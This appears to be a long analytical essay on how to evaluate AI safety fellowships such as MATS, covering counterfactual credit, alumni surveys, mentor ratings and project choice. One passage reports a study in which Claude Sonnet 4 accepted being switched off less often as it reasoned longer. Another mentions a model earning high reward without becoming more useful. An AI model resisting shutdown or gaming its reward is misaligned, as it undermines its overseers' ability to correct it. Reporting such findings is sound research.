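Some people conclude from patterns like this that a fellowship should be judged by its few best results. A failed project uses a few months of funding and some of a mentor's time, while a successful one can give a field a new method. Suppose one programme produces 100 competent papers, each worth one unit, and another produces 95 worthless papers and five worth 40 units each. The second has produced twice as much value, although its median paper is worth nothing. An organiser who tried to raise the median or the publication rate might drop the projects that could have led to those five papers.

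MATS has defended its choice of projects in similar terms, writing in *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem* that projects that often "touch reality" tend to have the highest expected value. It also backs more speculative research for its "exploration value", because such research might contribute to a paradigm shift, and as a hedge in case the main approach is wrong.

The argument holds only if usefulness is as unevenly spread as citations, which nobody has shown. Some of a paper's citations come from its earlier ones, because researchers find papers through the reference lists of other papers. A method with 1,000 citations may be only a few times as useful as one with 50, or no more useful.

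Even if usefulness is heavy-tailed, a handful of successes is poor evidence of how good a programme is. If two equally good programmes each run 100 projects, and every project has a 2% chance of becoming a major result, each programme should expect two major results. But each also has a 13% chance of having none and a 14% chance of having four or more. If one programme had four and the other had none, the difference could easily be luck. A longer record would reduce the role of luck, but it wouldn't show that the programme caused the successes, because the same mentors might have done the same research with other junior colleagues.

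The best results also take time to appear. MATS's five most cited papers all came from its winter 2022–23 and summer 2023 cohorts, which had 118 fellows in total. MATS planned for about that many in summer 2026 alone, so its top five papers mostly reflect the much smaller programme it ran three years ago.

A steadier test would compare each paper with others on the same subject from the same month, and count how many are in the most cited tenth. With 215 papers of average appeal, about 21 or 22 would be in that tenth by chance, and more than about 30 would be hard to attribute to luck. This test focuses on unusually successful work but uses every paper, so the result wouldn't depend on one or two highly cited ones.

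## How much credit a fellowship deserves

A fellowship can produce excellent papers and still add little, if the same people would have written them anyway. Its counterfactual credit is the value of what happened with the programme minus the value of what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second quantity, so any estimate depends on guesses about what the fellow would have done instead, whether the mentor would have run the same project with someone else, and what the mentor would have achieved in the hours spent supervising.

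A simple model combines these guesses. Let *P* be the value of the paper, *F* the value of what the fellow would have produced elsewhere, and *D* the value of the mentor's own work that supervision displaced. Let *q* be the probability that the mentor would have run the same project with an equally good junior colleague. If so, the programme only swapped one newcomer for another, and its credit is roughly zero. If not, the field gained the paper and lost the two alternatives. On average:

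credit = (1 − *q*) × (*P* − *F* − *D*)

Suppose the paper is worth 10 units, what the fellow would otherwise have done is worth 1, and the work the mentor gave up is worth 3. The programme then earns 3 units of credit if *q* is 50% and 0.6 if *q* is 90%. The credit is negative if the mentor would have done something more valuable than the paper. The model leaves out what the fellow learned, so it understates the credit of a programme that mainly trains people.

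### Counting four papers

Organisers usually count papers instead. Full counting gives the programme a whole paper if at least one author was a fellow, while fractional counting gives it only the fraction of authors who were fellows. Four of the best-known papers on MATS's research page show how much the total depends on which rule is used.

| Paper | Authors | MATS fellows | Full counting | Fractional counting |
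|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Activation addition | 7 | 3 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Emergent misalignment | 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.13 |
| Total | 39 | 6 | 4 | 0.81 |

The programme therefore produced four papers by full counting, or about four-fifths of one if credit is split equally among authors. Neither figure measures what the programme added beyond what would have happened without it. Meg Tong ran most of the tests of the five assistants in the sycophancy study, which is far more than a nineteenth of the work, but her co-authors might have found someone else to run them. Full counting is right only if a paper would not exist without the programme and everyone involved would otherwise have done nothing useful.

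Fractional counts are also sensitive to mistakes in the list of fellows. If the list had missed a second fellow on the sparse autoencoder paper, the full count would still be one paper, but the fractional count would double to 0.4. MATS's list does have inconsistencies. It names Alex Cloud as a fellow on one recent paper but not on another he co-wrote, and it names no fellow for an essay whose only author is Sanjana Iyer. It lists David Chanin and Sara Price, both fellows in earlier cohorts, only as authors on 2026 papers. That is reasonable if MATS credits people only for work they did as fellows, but MATS doesn't state a rule. No fellow is obviously missing from the list for the four papers above.

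### When two programmes claim one paper

Martín Soto, who also co-wrote the emergent misalignment paper, is presumably the PIBBSS fellow of that name who studied decision-making algorithms in 2023. PIBBSS could therefore list the paper as alumni work while MATS lists it as Daniel Tan's, and a funder adding up the two lists would count it twice. With fractional counting, each programme would get an eighth of the credit.

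Fractional counting doesn't help when one person has attended two programmes. One alumnus researched AI hardware supply chains at both SPAR and MATS, under different mentors. Both programmes could claim his full share of the credit unless they divide it. Two programmes can also claim the same paper through its mentor. Joseph Bloom, a former MATS fellow, mentored the LASR Labs paper *A is for Absorption*, and MATS mentions the paper in its profile of him.

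Employers also have a claim to credit. When Anthropic announced its fellowship, it listed earlier papers that its researchers had written with outside collaborators. These included the study of debate between persuasive models, which MATS had partly funded, and a paper on training models to resist harmful behaviour, apparently the one on which MATS names five fellows. Anthropic did not present either as fellowship output, since its programme had not yet begun, but both papers support the reputations of Anthropic and MATS.

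Counterfactual credit makes the overlap worse. Suppose a paper needed both a fellow trained by one programme and a salary paid by another. Each programme can correctly claim counterfactual credit for the whole paper, because the paper wouldn't exist without it, so the credits add up to two papers. A funder deciding whether to close one of the programmes should count the whole paper as lost, but a funder adding up the field's output should split the paper between them.

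### What fellows would otherwise have done

Rocket, Gil and colleagues (2023) asked fellows in MATS's summer 2023 cohort of 60 how they would probably have spent the summer without the programme. Half said they might have done independent research, 46% might have studied on their own and 41% might have worked at a tech company. Fellows could choose several answers, so these percentages overlap and do not show how many would have produced research. Thirteen said they would probably have done research with a mentor elsewhere. One of them would have worked with the same mentor remotely, "doing the same thing but in a much worse environment".

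At the start of the next programme, in winter 2023–24, Rocket and colleagues told fellows to pick the single most likely alternative to MATS, although their summary describes the question as allowing several answers. If each fellow gave one answer, 37% would have done alignment research anyway, 24% without a mentor and 13% with one. Another 21% would have worked at a tech company outside the field, and 13% would have taken classes. One fellow would have joined the Astra Fellowship, a similar programme running in Berkeley at the same time, so for that fellow MATS deserves credit only for the difference between the two programmes.

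These answers are forecasts by people who had never tried the alternative. Someone who plans to spend a summer on independent research may give up after three weeks or never find a good question, so the 37% probably overstates how much research would have happened without the fellowship. But it could also be an underestimate, because people who win a place that 85% of applicants don't get are likely to have good alternatives, including some they had not yet looked for.

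Fellows' opinions after the programme are more favourable. In summer 2023, 17 of the 60 fellows answered an optional survey comparing MATS with their alternative plans. Nine thought they would have spent their time "somewhat less usefully" without MATS, and eight "much less usefully". Fellows who felt they had wasted the summer had little reason to answer.

MATS reports that 78% of respondents to the 2024 alumni survey said their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. That can't be 78% of all 72 respondents, which would be 56 people, because only about 49 had published. It is more likely 78% of those 49, or about 38 people.

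Combining "possibly" and "probably" hides most of the information. If "possibly" means a 25% chance that the publication depended on MATS and "probably" means 75%, publication depended on MATS for between 20% and 59% of the publishing alumni. The lower figure assumes that all 38 alumni in the combined group meant "possibly", and the higher figure assumes that they all meant "probably". Both assume that the other 22% would certainly have published without MATS.

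MATS could still have helped people who would have published without it. In the same survey, 10% of alumni said that MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. Only 8% said it had made the quality "much higher". Getting a result six months earlier has some value in a field that changes this fast, but much less than getting one that would not otherwise exist.

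Some alumni also described drawbacks. One would otherwise have spent more time learning to code, and another's relationship with a doctoral supervisor suffered slightly. A third said that the research proposal and the talk took a lot of time away from research. One found the experience slightly negative overall and said that it slowed their involvement in the field. Unhappy alumni were probably less likely to answer.

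The 2025 alumni survey asked how MATS had helped. Thirty-two respondents mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a reference from their mentor. Skills were the most common single answer, although the analysis on MATS's selection pages concludes that alumni named them less often than connections and credentials. The difference affects how much credit MATS deserves, because better skills can lead to research that nobody else would have done, while a stronger CV may only change which applicant gets a job.

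MATS also publishes testimonials, which are the weakest evidence because it chooses them. One alumnus, who had planned to study a branch of mathematics because he liked it, says he learned more than three times as fast as he would have alone. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, says the organisation "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS". His claim is more convincing than general praise because he explains how the programme helped. He says founders have to know and trust each other, and MATS let several of Apollo's founders watch one another work before they committed to anything. If he is right, MATS deserves some credit for all of Apollo's later research, most of which a list of fellows' papers would miss.

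### Whether the project would have happened anyway

It is hard to give MATS full credit for the sparse autoencoder paper. Anthropic published a similar study within three weeks, so its researchers must have started well before the fellow's paper appeared. Other researchers would have learned of the method that autumn anyway. The MATS project added an independent confirmation on open models and a few weeks' head start. Without the MATS paper, many of its citations would presumably have gone to Anthropic's study.

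The team found emergent misalignment by accident, so it is harder to argue that someone else would soon have found it. But Tan was one of eight authors, and the others might have made the discovery without him. So a programme can deserve little credit for a project even when other researchers were very unlikely to do the same work.

Where a research question came from is a rough guide to *q*. In the summer 2023 survey, about a quarter of fellows had complete control over their research direction, about a quarter were assigned a project or picked one from a list, and the rest fell in between. A mentor with a list of projects would probably have found someone else to do the best ones. A project that a fellow came up with is less likely to have happened without that fellow, although some fellows would have pursued their idea anyway. Remmelt Ellen thinks Adam Shimi would have written about as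 many posts on goal-directedness without AI Safety Camp, which is a rare case of an organiser giving up credit for this reason.

Anthropic's mentors were already supervising outsiders before the company had a fellowship. The fellowship's announcement mentions about a dozen projects with external collaborators completed in the previous year, many of them published at top venues. The pilot that followed was about the same size, so some of its projects might have gone ahead informally. That argument is much weaker for today's far larger programme, because ad hoc arrangements are unlikely to have grown that much. The earlier projects also don't fully show what would happen without fellowships, because MATS was already paying some of the collaborators.

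### What supervision displaces

Rocket and colleagues also surveyed the mentors of the winter 2023–24 cohort. Of those who answered, 74% said mentoring had taken time from projects they pursued outside MATS. The other 26% would have spent some of that time on projects they had no room for during the programme. 95% said that taking on one more fellow would have slowed their own work. The question didn't measure by how much, so a mentor who would have lost an hour a week would give the same answer as one who would have dropped a paper.

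Mentoring seems to take little time, about 20 hours of a mentor's for 400 of a fellow's. On those figures, it is worthwhile if an hour of the fellow's work is worth more than a twentieth of an hour of the mentor's. The true threshold is higher because the 20 hours include only communication with the fellow, not the time a mentor spends choosing among applicants. However, "advancing my particular projects" was among the benefits mentors mentioned most often, so fellows did some of the work that mentoring supposedly displaced.

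Some mentors would have mentored for another programme instead, and Rocket and colleagues thought these mentors might have had the Astra Fellowship in mind. In those cases, MATS may have mostly moved a mentor from one programme to another. When MATS chooses mentors, it considers what each candidate would do without its support and whether universities or employers already supply them with enough junior researchers.

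### Better comparisons

The most informative way to measure a fellowship's effect would be to compare applicants who narrowly got in with applicants who narrowly missed. The two groups should be otherwise alike, so a later gap between them would estimate the fellowship's effect relative to whatever the second group did instead. When a score cutoff decides admission, economists call this a regression discontinuity design.

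MATS now has such a score, but its cut-off is too low to be useful. MATS's *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* (2026) describes how the programme chose its summer 2026 cohort from about 2,200 applicants. A language model graded the applications, and the roughly 600 people with the highest combined scores went on to the final stage, where mentors ranked those who had applied to them. On the empirical research track, mentors ranked none of the 14 lowest-scoring applicants who had advanced in the normal way. People just above and just below the cut-off were therefore almost all rejected, so comparing them would show nothing about the fellowship's effect.

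The useful comparison is between the last applicant to receive an offer and the first on the waiting list. MATS (2026) made about 120 offers that summer and put about 63 people on the waiting list. Each mentor ranked applicants separately, so the comparison would have to be between people on the same mentor's list.

MATS selects fellows imprecisely, which helps this experiment. MATS's *Cross-cohort validation & discovery (7.0–10.0)* (2026) found that information from applications explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a coding test predicted who got in but had almost no relation to those ratings. Applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff may therefore differ by little more than luck.

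One cohort would still be too small unless the effect were large. With 60 people in each group, a difference between publication rates of 75% and 55% would be distinguishable from chance, but a difference between 70% and 60% would not. Detecting the smaller difference reliably would take about 350 people in each group, or six cohorts, which MATS could collect in two years at three cohorts a year.

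A simpler project is to look up what rejected applicants went on to publish. MATS has the names of everyone it turned down, but its publication record covers only fellows. Some of those it turned down apply again. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* (2026) found that mentors ranked 15.2% of the 567 returning applicants for summer 2026, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. This may be because people improve considerably without the programme, or because only the strongest apply again. MATS can't tell which, because it didn't record when returning applicants had applied before or how far they had got. Its analysis recommends recording both.

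The 20 people who took Neel Nanda's training in late 2023 but did not reach the main programme are another possible comparison group. They had the same preparation as the ten he chose, but he chose mainly on the quality of their research, so a simple comparison would overstate the programme's effect.

To estimate *q*, organisers could ask mentors before each cohort to list the projects they would run without any fellows, then check two years later which of those projects someone had completed. Asking afterwards is less reliable, because a mentor who has just finished a paper with a fellow may struggle to imagine doing it with someone else. The best test would be a lottery among borderline applicants, which would lower the cohort's quality only slightly if MATS is right that the applicants it only just rejects are generally quite talented.

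No AI safety fellowship appears to have published any of these comparisons. MATS's overview of its selection process covers 31 analyses and describes no follow-up of rejected applicants. The cut-off design has been used in other fields. *The effects of an early career international mobility grant on scientific performance* applied it to a grant for early-career researchers, using data from the Dutch Research Council, and found that applicants who did not get the grant were as likely to continue in academia as those who did. The rejected applicants seem to have found other ways to start a career. A Dutch research grant differs from ten weeks with a mentor in Berkeley, but the finding is a reason for caution about the share of alumni who stay in the field, a figure that fellowships like to report.

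## Ratings by mentors and disputes over relevance to safety

Mentors judge fellows' work long before reviewers see it, and they know things reviewers can't, such as which experiments failed and how much help the fellow needed. But mentors choose their own fellows and often shape the projects, so when they rate a fellow they are partly rating their own decisions.

MATS has described its ratings in the most detail. Rocket and colleagues give the questions used to rate the summer 2023 cohort, in which mentors scored fellows from 1 to 10 on four qualities.

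| Quality | Meaning of 10 | Meaning of 5 | Meaning of 1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical skill | World class | Average for a researcher in the area | Complete novice | 7.0 |
| Knowledge of the field | Fluent in the plans of every major alignment organisation | – | Complete novice | 6.7 |
| Research judgement | Could lead a research team | Notices when stuck, but may not find a better direction | Needs significant guidance | 7.1 |
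| Motivation | Cares most, by far, about good outcomes from AI | Might switch if the work became too inconvenient | Works on alignment for other reasons | 8.9 |

MATS then asked mentors to consider these scores and answer "how strongly do you support the scholar's research continuing?" The average answer was 8.1.

None of the five questions is about whether the fellow's results are correct or important. The ratings also look generous. A 5 for technical skill meant an average researcher in the area, but fellows scored 7.0 on average, even though the programme exists to bring newcomers into the field.

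PIBBSS reported that a mentor in its 2024 fellowship called some of the work "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability). The mentor apparently thought it was better than about 70% of papers on the subject, but it is unclear whether the comparison was with all preprints or only with papers at good conferences.

### What 7 out of 10 means

For summer 2023, MATS reported that mentors rated their enthusiasm for the research continuing at 7 or higher for 94% of fellows. A commenter objected that people usually treat 7 and 8 as neutral scores, so the figure was closer to "6% of scholars failed" than to "94% of scholars succeeded". Companies treat 7 and 8 as neutral when they calculate a net promoter score, which is the share of customers who answer 9 or 10 minus the share who answer 6 or lower.

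MATS replied that it had told mentors that a 10 meant they would be very disappointed if the research stopped, a 5 that they were on the fence, and a 1 that they would be fine with it stopping. By these definitions, a 7 is mildly positive. MATS added that 18% of projects had received a 10 and 28% a 9. That puts 46% of projects at 9 or 10, 48% at 7 or 8, and 6% lower.

One participant said that people tend to give inflated scores however an organiser labels the scale. A MATS mentor said they had done the opposite, giving 7s and 8s to fellows they were excited about because a 9 or 10 felt wrong unless the fellow obviously deserved it. So a 7 could mean polite indifference from one mentor and enthusiasm from another. Rocket and colleagues acknowledged that mentors have different standards and that some did not answer the survey.

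The 46% figure is more informative than the 94% figure, because a mentor who only wants to be polite can give an 8 and no higher. The 94% mainly shows that mentors rarely gave low marks.

For the next cohort, MATS changed the question and the scale. Rocket and colleagues asked how strongly mentors believed the fellow should receive further support, and a 5 now meant that the mentor "moderately" preferred the fellow to continue. A mentor with the same mild enthusiasm should therefore have given a lower number than before, but the average was again 8.1. Most of the mentors were new, so the two averages are not strictly comparable. Still, the result suggests mentors pick a number that feels like a good mark and pay little attention to the definitions.

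Mentors of that cohort also forecast what each fellow could achieve within a year if they wanted to. They thought 43 of 56 fellows (77%) could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 23 could get a job offer from a safety team at an AI company, and nine could found a research organisation. More than two years later, 65% of the fellows MATS's publication record lists from that cohort had at least one publication. This doesn't prove the mentors wrong, because they were forecasting ability and some fellows had other plans, but it does mean their forecast isn't a reliable prediction of how many papers will appear.

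### Four scores that move together

In later cohorts, mentors rated fellows on domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the programme's mission. MATS's *C2 — What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* averages the four ratings into one score for each fellow. MATS's *D5 — Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* tests whether the four ratings are separate by finding the single combination that captures the most variation between fellows. If the ratings were unrelated, that combination would capture about 25% of the variation. In cohorts 6 to 9 it captured between 60% and 69%, which implies an average correlation between pairs of ratings of roughly 0.5 to 0.6.

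MATS attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor who likes a fellow rates them higher on everything. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if good researchers also tended to know the field better and care more about it. Either way, a fellow's rating for research execution mostly reflects the mentor's overall impression of the fellow.

MATS also found that average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 from the sixth cohort to the ninth, even though it changed how it selected the ninth. Fellows may have been equally good throughout, or mentors may compare each fellow with others they have recently supervised, in which case the ratings could not show whether a programme was improving.

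### Do graded plans predict anything?

MATS also grades fellows' research plans. In winter 2023–24, a plan could earn 20 points for the threat it addressed, 40 for its "theory of change" (the argument for how the research would reduce that threat) and 40 for the planned work. The median total was 76. Audience members graded fellows' closing talks, giving up to 50 points for content, 30 for why the work mattered and 20 for style. The average was 86.

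MATS's *D6 — Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?*, part of the unsigned May 2026 analysis, tested whether plan scores agreed with mentors' ratings or predicted publication. It used rank correlations, which compare how two measures rank the same people. A value of 1 means the same order, −1 the reverse, and 0 no relationship.

| MATS cohort | Plan score and mentor rating | Fellows compared | Plan score and having published | Fellows compared |
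|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.23 | 72 | 0.08 | 76 |
| 8 | 0.11 | 98 | −0.03 | 100 |
| 9 | 0.06 | 86 | 0.04 | 87 |

If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.23 means that, of two fellows picked at random from the seventh cohort, the one with the better plan would also have the higher mentor rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the eighth and ninth cohorts, the figures would be about 54% and 52%. Plan scores are therefore nearly useless for predicting which fellows a mentor will rate highly, and even less useful for predicting who will publish.

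The samples are too small to show that the correlation between plan scores and mentors' ratings weakened from cohort to cohort, as MATS says it did. With 72 fellows, a measured correlation of 0.23 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0 to 0.44, so the fall to 0.06 could easily be chance. The ninth cohort's publication figure is particularly weak evidence, because only 12 of its fellows had published. Even if plan scores had ranked those 12 above everyone else, the correlation could have reached only about 0.6.

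Low correlations don't show that the graders did a poor job either. More than half the points in the winter 2023–24 rubric were for explaining why the project would make AI safer, which mentors' ratings barely cover and conference reviewers may not care about. In summer 2023, some fellows neglected the plan because they already had funding or did not want an extension, and some mentors told fellows to put their research first, so a strong researcher could easily have handed in a weak plan.

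The mentors' ratings may also be at fault. If one mentor gives a 7 where another would give a 9, pooling their fellows' ratings hides some of the real agreement. MATS recommends mentors' ratings as the cleaner measure of how well a fellow did, but this analysis doesn't compare those ratings with publications, so it doesn't show that mentors are better at predicting publications.

All of these scores also come too early to measure a project's influence. In the discussion of *MATS Summer 2023 Postmortem*, MATS wrote that it is hard to judge the impact of a fellow's research until 3 to 12 months after the programme. It also thought that between one and five fellows might account for most of a cohort's impact, in which case an average rating would be a poor measure of that impact.

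### The argument over two Anthropic papers

A well-executed project may still do little to make AI safer. MATS chooses mentors partly by how much it expects their research to reduce catastrophic risk, and it considers relevance to safety again when it grades plans and talks. But a project can change after these checks, and the final paper may be about something else.

In August 2025 an Anthropic researcher recommended the company's fellowship online and praised its research. A critic replied that two papers from the latest round were not primarily about safety. One showed that AI models sometimes perform worse when they reason for longer. The other, *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), described a way to train a model without human labels. A defender of the programme answered that at least four of the six projects were aimed at safety, and that 5.25 was a fairer count. The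 defender thus counted the two disputed papers as 1.25 between them.

The critic judged papers by what they were mostly about, whether their methods would mainly make models more capable, and whether each test measured what its name suggested. The training paper used TruthfulQA, which sounds like a test of honesty but mostly checks whether a model knows the right answers to questions people commonly get wrong. He also argued that if the paper's method counted as safety research, so would any technique that lets AI systems train better ones.

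The defender said that the work on longer reasoning was part of a research effort that had run for several years and had strong ties to safety, and that the mentors cared about safety. He argued that research often changes direction, and that fellows who found something interesting should not have to leave with nothing published. He also estimated that the world invests about 30 times as much in making AI more capable as in making it safe, so one paper that helps both would change little. This is a good argument for publishing such papers, but it doesn't make them safety research. The critic's practical point also stands, since applicants to a safety fellowship would want to know that they might work on something else.

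Others argued about "safetywashing", meaning presenting ordinary AI research as safety work. The defender thought the term implied an intention to mislead. Another participant replied that commercial incentives can bias researchers who sincerely believe they are helping. A third, who knew several of the researchers, thought both papers were probably good for safety. Motives are hard for outsiders to check. Commercial incentives are a good reason to have people outside the company assess its papers, but they don't show whether a particular paper is useful.

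### Testing the criteria on one paper

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (Gema, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) is a good test because it includes both kinds of work. Six of its 14 authors were Anthropic fellows. The paper studies reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Longer reasoning usually improves answers, so the team designed tasks on which it might make them worse.

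Some tasks were trivial questions with distractions. A prompt might mention an apple and an orange, add several irrelevant probability puzzles, and then ask how many fruits there were, and the answer was always two. Claude Opus 4 got nearly every question right with little or no reasoning, but its accuracy dropped to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned for longer. In another task, models predicted students' grades. With more reasoning, Claude Opus 4 relied less on hours of study, the best predictor, and more on sleep and stress. The third kind of task was logic puzzles.

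The team also used 15 sets of questions about risks from advanced AI. One set tested whether models would accept being switched off. As Claude Sonnet 4 reasoned for longer, the share of its answers accepting this fell from 60% to 47%. The share for OpenAI's o3 rose from 72% to 76%, and DeepSeek R1's barely changed. Gema and colleagues state that most trends on the safety questions were weak or noisy, and that they focused on this set because its pattern was clear. Picking the clearest of 15 results tends to exaggerate an effect's size. Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning also often included doubts about whether its reluctance was real or simulated.

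| Criterion | Result for this paper |
|---|---|
| Main subject | General reasoning: four of the five problems listed in the abstract concern accuracy |
| Strength of the safety evidence | Weak: one model became consistently worse on one of 15 sets of questions |
| Purpose | Safety: the team wanted to find flaws that current training may encourage |
| Likely users | Both: developers can fix the reasoning errors, and safety testers learn to vary the length of reasoning |

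The critic is right about the paper's main subject, but the paper's advice to safety testers is useful because a model that seems safe when it answers quickly might behave differently when it has more time. Another way to sort the experiments is by whether a company that cared only about selling a better product would have run them. It probably would have tested the distractions and the puzzles, since customers would notice errors there. It would have had much less reason to ask a model how it felt about being switched off.

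The training paper is harder to classify. In its method, a model labels a set of examples, is trained on most of those labels, and then relabels the rest. This repeats until the labels predict one another well. The critic objected that many different sets of values are self-consistent, so consistency can't ensure that a more powerful AI system has good values. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) partly answers this by treating the method as a search for the answers that are most probable together under the original model, which rules out many consistent but strange sets of answers. But the most probable answers could be false or harmful, so the critic's main objection still holds.

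The same follow-up groups the method with debate, the approach to supervising AI systems that MATS fellows helped test, and describes both as ways for a model to improve itself without outside supervision. The defender could cite the connection with debate, and the critic could cite the self-improvement. Four of the round's six projects count as safety research if neither paper does, and all six count if both do. A publication rate would be the same in either case.

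## Whether short programmes favour quick experiments

Both of the disputed Anthropic papers reported experiments that fellows could finish within months, and the length of the fellowship may have influenced the choice of subject. Fellows need a visible result by a fixed date, because mentors, funders and employers will judge them by that result. A quick experiment, such as asking an existing model a few thousand questions, is more likely to produce one in time than slow work, such as developing a new theory. Mentors and fellows may therefore choose quick experiments even when slower work would be more useful to the field.

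### The argument in numbers

Suppose a quick project takes ten weeks and has an 80% chance of a result worth 1 unit. A deep project would produce a result worth 10 units if it succeeded, but it has a 5% chance of success within ten weeks and a 50% chance within fifty. Over ten weeks, the quick project has an expected value of 0.8 and the deep one 0.5. Over fifty weeks, five quick projects have a combined expected value of 4 and the deep project has an expected value of 5.

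The table also covers programmes of intermediate length. It assumes that the deep project's chance of success rises steadily between the tenth week and the fiftieth, and that quick projects produce 0.08 units a week.

| Time available | Quick projects | One deep project |
|---|---|---|
| 10 weeks, a main programme at MATS | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 17 weeks, about the length of Anthropic's programme | 1.4 | 1.3 |
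| 36 weeks, a main programme and a six-month extension | 2.9 | 3.4 |
| 50 weeks | 4.0 | 5.0 |

Quick and deep projects are level at about 19 weeks, so a six-month extension makes the deep project the better choice. But a fellow chooses a project before knowing whether there will be an extension, and 95% of deep projects have no result after ten weeks. Suppose a fellow with a quick project has an 80% chance of an extension. The expected total is 0.8 + 0.8 × 2.1, or about 2.5 units. A deep project beats that only if its fellow has at least a 67% chance of an extension. Organisers who want deep projects therefore have to be willing to give extensions to fellows whose work is unfinished.

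Even with more time, a fellow who mainly wants a publication still has an incentive to choose quick projects. After a year of them, the chance of at least one success is above 99.9%, compared with 50% for the deep project. A programme where every fellow did quick projects would report twice the publication rate of one where every fellow did a deep project, but would produce a fifth less value.

This depends on the invented value of 10. If a deep result were worth less than 8 units, quick work would also come out ahead over the full year. Nobody has measured the real ratio. Quick work can be very valuable, since many of the best-known fellowship results, including emergent misalignment, came from cheap experiments on existing models. But if few fellows attempt anything slower, most successes will come from quick work whichever kind is better.

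### Whether the deadline decides the project

The best evidence that fellows choose projects they can publish comes from MATS's surveys about career obstacles. In summer 2023, more fellows named their publication record as an obstacle at the end of the programme than at the start. In winter 2023–24, the reverse was true. Rocket and colleagues thought the later fellows had concentrated on a publishable project instead of repeatedly changing direction or doing work they couldn't publish, which matched their own observations. An organiser could reasonably count that as progress, but it is also what we would expect if the time-limit argument is right. The winter programme was two weeks longer, which may also have helped.

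Ten weeks seems too short for much of what mentors want. Far fewer mentors than expected said the winter programme had advanced their own research agenda. Rocket and colleagues attributed this mainly to first-time mentors expecting more than a ten-week programme could deliver.

Anthropic says that its fellows work on "empirical research questions" and aim for a public output such as a paper, so the programme would not suit someone who wanted to spend four months on a proof. This doesn't show that the four-month limit is the reason for the empirical focus, because the questions also have to fit Anthropic's research priorities, and a company with its own models has good reasons to prefer experiments.

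Interpretability featured in 52% of the closing talks in MATS's winter 2023–24 cohort and filled the whole first day of the symposium. MATS planned to reduce its share. The high share is some evidence that short programmes favour quick experiments, but it is weaker than it looks because interpretability projects are not always quick experiments. One interpretability paper from that cohort tested 102 strategies for proving how well a small model performs, and another proposed a mathematical account of why some of a network's parameters have no effect. The choice of mentors also explains part of the 52%, since Neel Nanda, who specialises in interpretability, supervised ten of the 63 fellows.

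Rocket and colleagues at MATS estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers, so a MATS cohort of about 60 was equal to 12% of it. They worried that supporting too many mentors with the same style of research could unintentionally change the make-up of the field.

### Theory in ten or twelve weeks

At least five of the 19 papers that MATS lists with a citation count from that winter's cohort are mainly theoretical. In one, Thomas Kwa, Drake Thomas and a co-author proved that a common training safeguard, a penalty for moving too far from the original model, can fail if the reward signal occasionally contains enormous errors. The model can then earn a very high reward without becoming any more useful. In another, Ali Cataltepe and his mentor Vanessa Kosoy used category theory, an abstract branch of mathematics, to describe how complex an algorithm has to be to learn certain environments.

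The five papers have 28 citations between them, about 2% of the cohort's total. A fellow who expects employers to look at citations has a reason to avoid theory, however long the programme lasts.

PIBBSS, which recruits mostly people with doctorates, supports more work of this kind. At least five of the 12 projects it lists from its three-month fellowship in 2024 were mainly mathematical or conceptual. Magdalena Wache developed a formal theory of how causes at one level of description relate to causes at another, and PIBBSS reported that it was close to publishable "in a short time". Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor in Toronto, extended results in Bayesian statistics that other researchers use to study how models learn. He is presumably also the Liokumovich who co-wrote one of the five theoretical MATS papers, so the two programmes' examples are not entirely independent.

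These projects show that a short programme can produce theory, at least when the fellow arrives with the necessary mathematics, though the time limit may still have an effect. PIBBSS also reported that its 2024 projects had more to do with present-day AI systems than its 2023 projects did, and it planned to balance technical and theoretical work better in 2025.

Some programmes reserve a separate place for theory. The summer 2026 MATS cohort had a stream run by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which is known for theoretical work, and a much larger "megastream" of mentors for empirical research. Even in the ARC stream, most fellows were to work on several projects.

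### One cohort, sorted by method

Michala and colleagues summarise each project from MATS's summer 2025 cohort in a sentence or two. Ten projects appear as both a talk and a poster, and counting each project once gives 71. The table sorts them by main method.

| Main method | Projects | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments on AI models and systems | 53 | 75% |
| Policy, strategy and security standards | 10 | 14% |
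| Mathematical theory | 5 | 7% |
| Software for testing models | 3 | 4% |

A few projects are hard to classify. One is a protocol for checking what a data centre is computing, which is engineering done for policy purposes, and it appears under policy in the table. Moving some of these projects to other categories would change the shares by a few percentage points, and experiments would still be by far the largest category.

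Three of the 57 mentors supervised all five theoretical projects. Richard Ngo and Michael Dennis had two each, and Fernando Rosas had one. If MATS had not invited them, the cohort would have had no mathematical theory, and with ten more mentors like them, theory might have made up a quarter of the projects. The organisers' choice of mentors therefore explains the mix of projects at least as well as the fellows' deadlines do.

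Only 11 of the 71 projects (15%) were in the interpretability track. MATS seems to have reduced interpretability's share since winter 2023–24, although a track is a narrower category than a subject featured in a talk. But it mostly replaced that work with other experiments. The largest track in 2025, with 21 projects, covered ways to supervise and control AI systems, and none of its projects was mainly theoretical.

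Longer funding doesn't appear to have encouraged theory either. The share of MATS fellows who went on to an extension rose from 57% in the winter 2023–24 cohort to about three-quarters (75 of 98) in the summer 2025 cohort. If the deadline were the main obstacle to theory, theory should have become more common as extensions did.

A project's method is also an imperfect guide to how long it takes. At least 18 of the 137 projects SPAR offered in its spring 2026 round were on policy or strategy. One was to compare three to five existing regulatory systems, such as controls on explosives, to judge whether screening orders for synthetic DNA is likely to work. It involves no experiment, but a part-time participant could finish it in three months. An experiment that follows a model through a long training run, by contrast, can take longer than a proof.

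### Whether the whole field leans the same way

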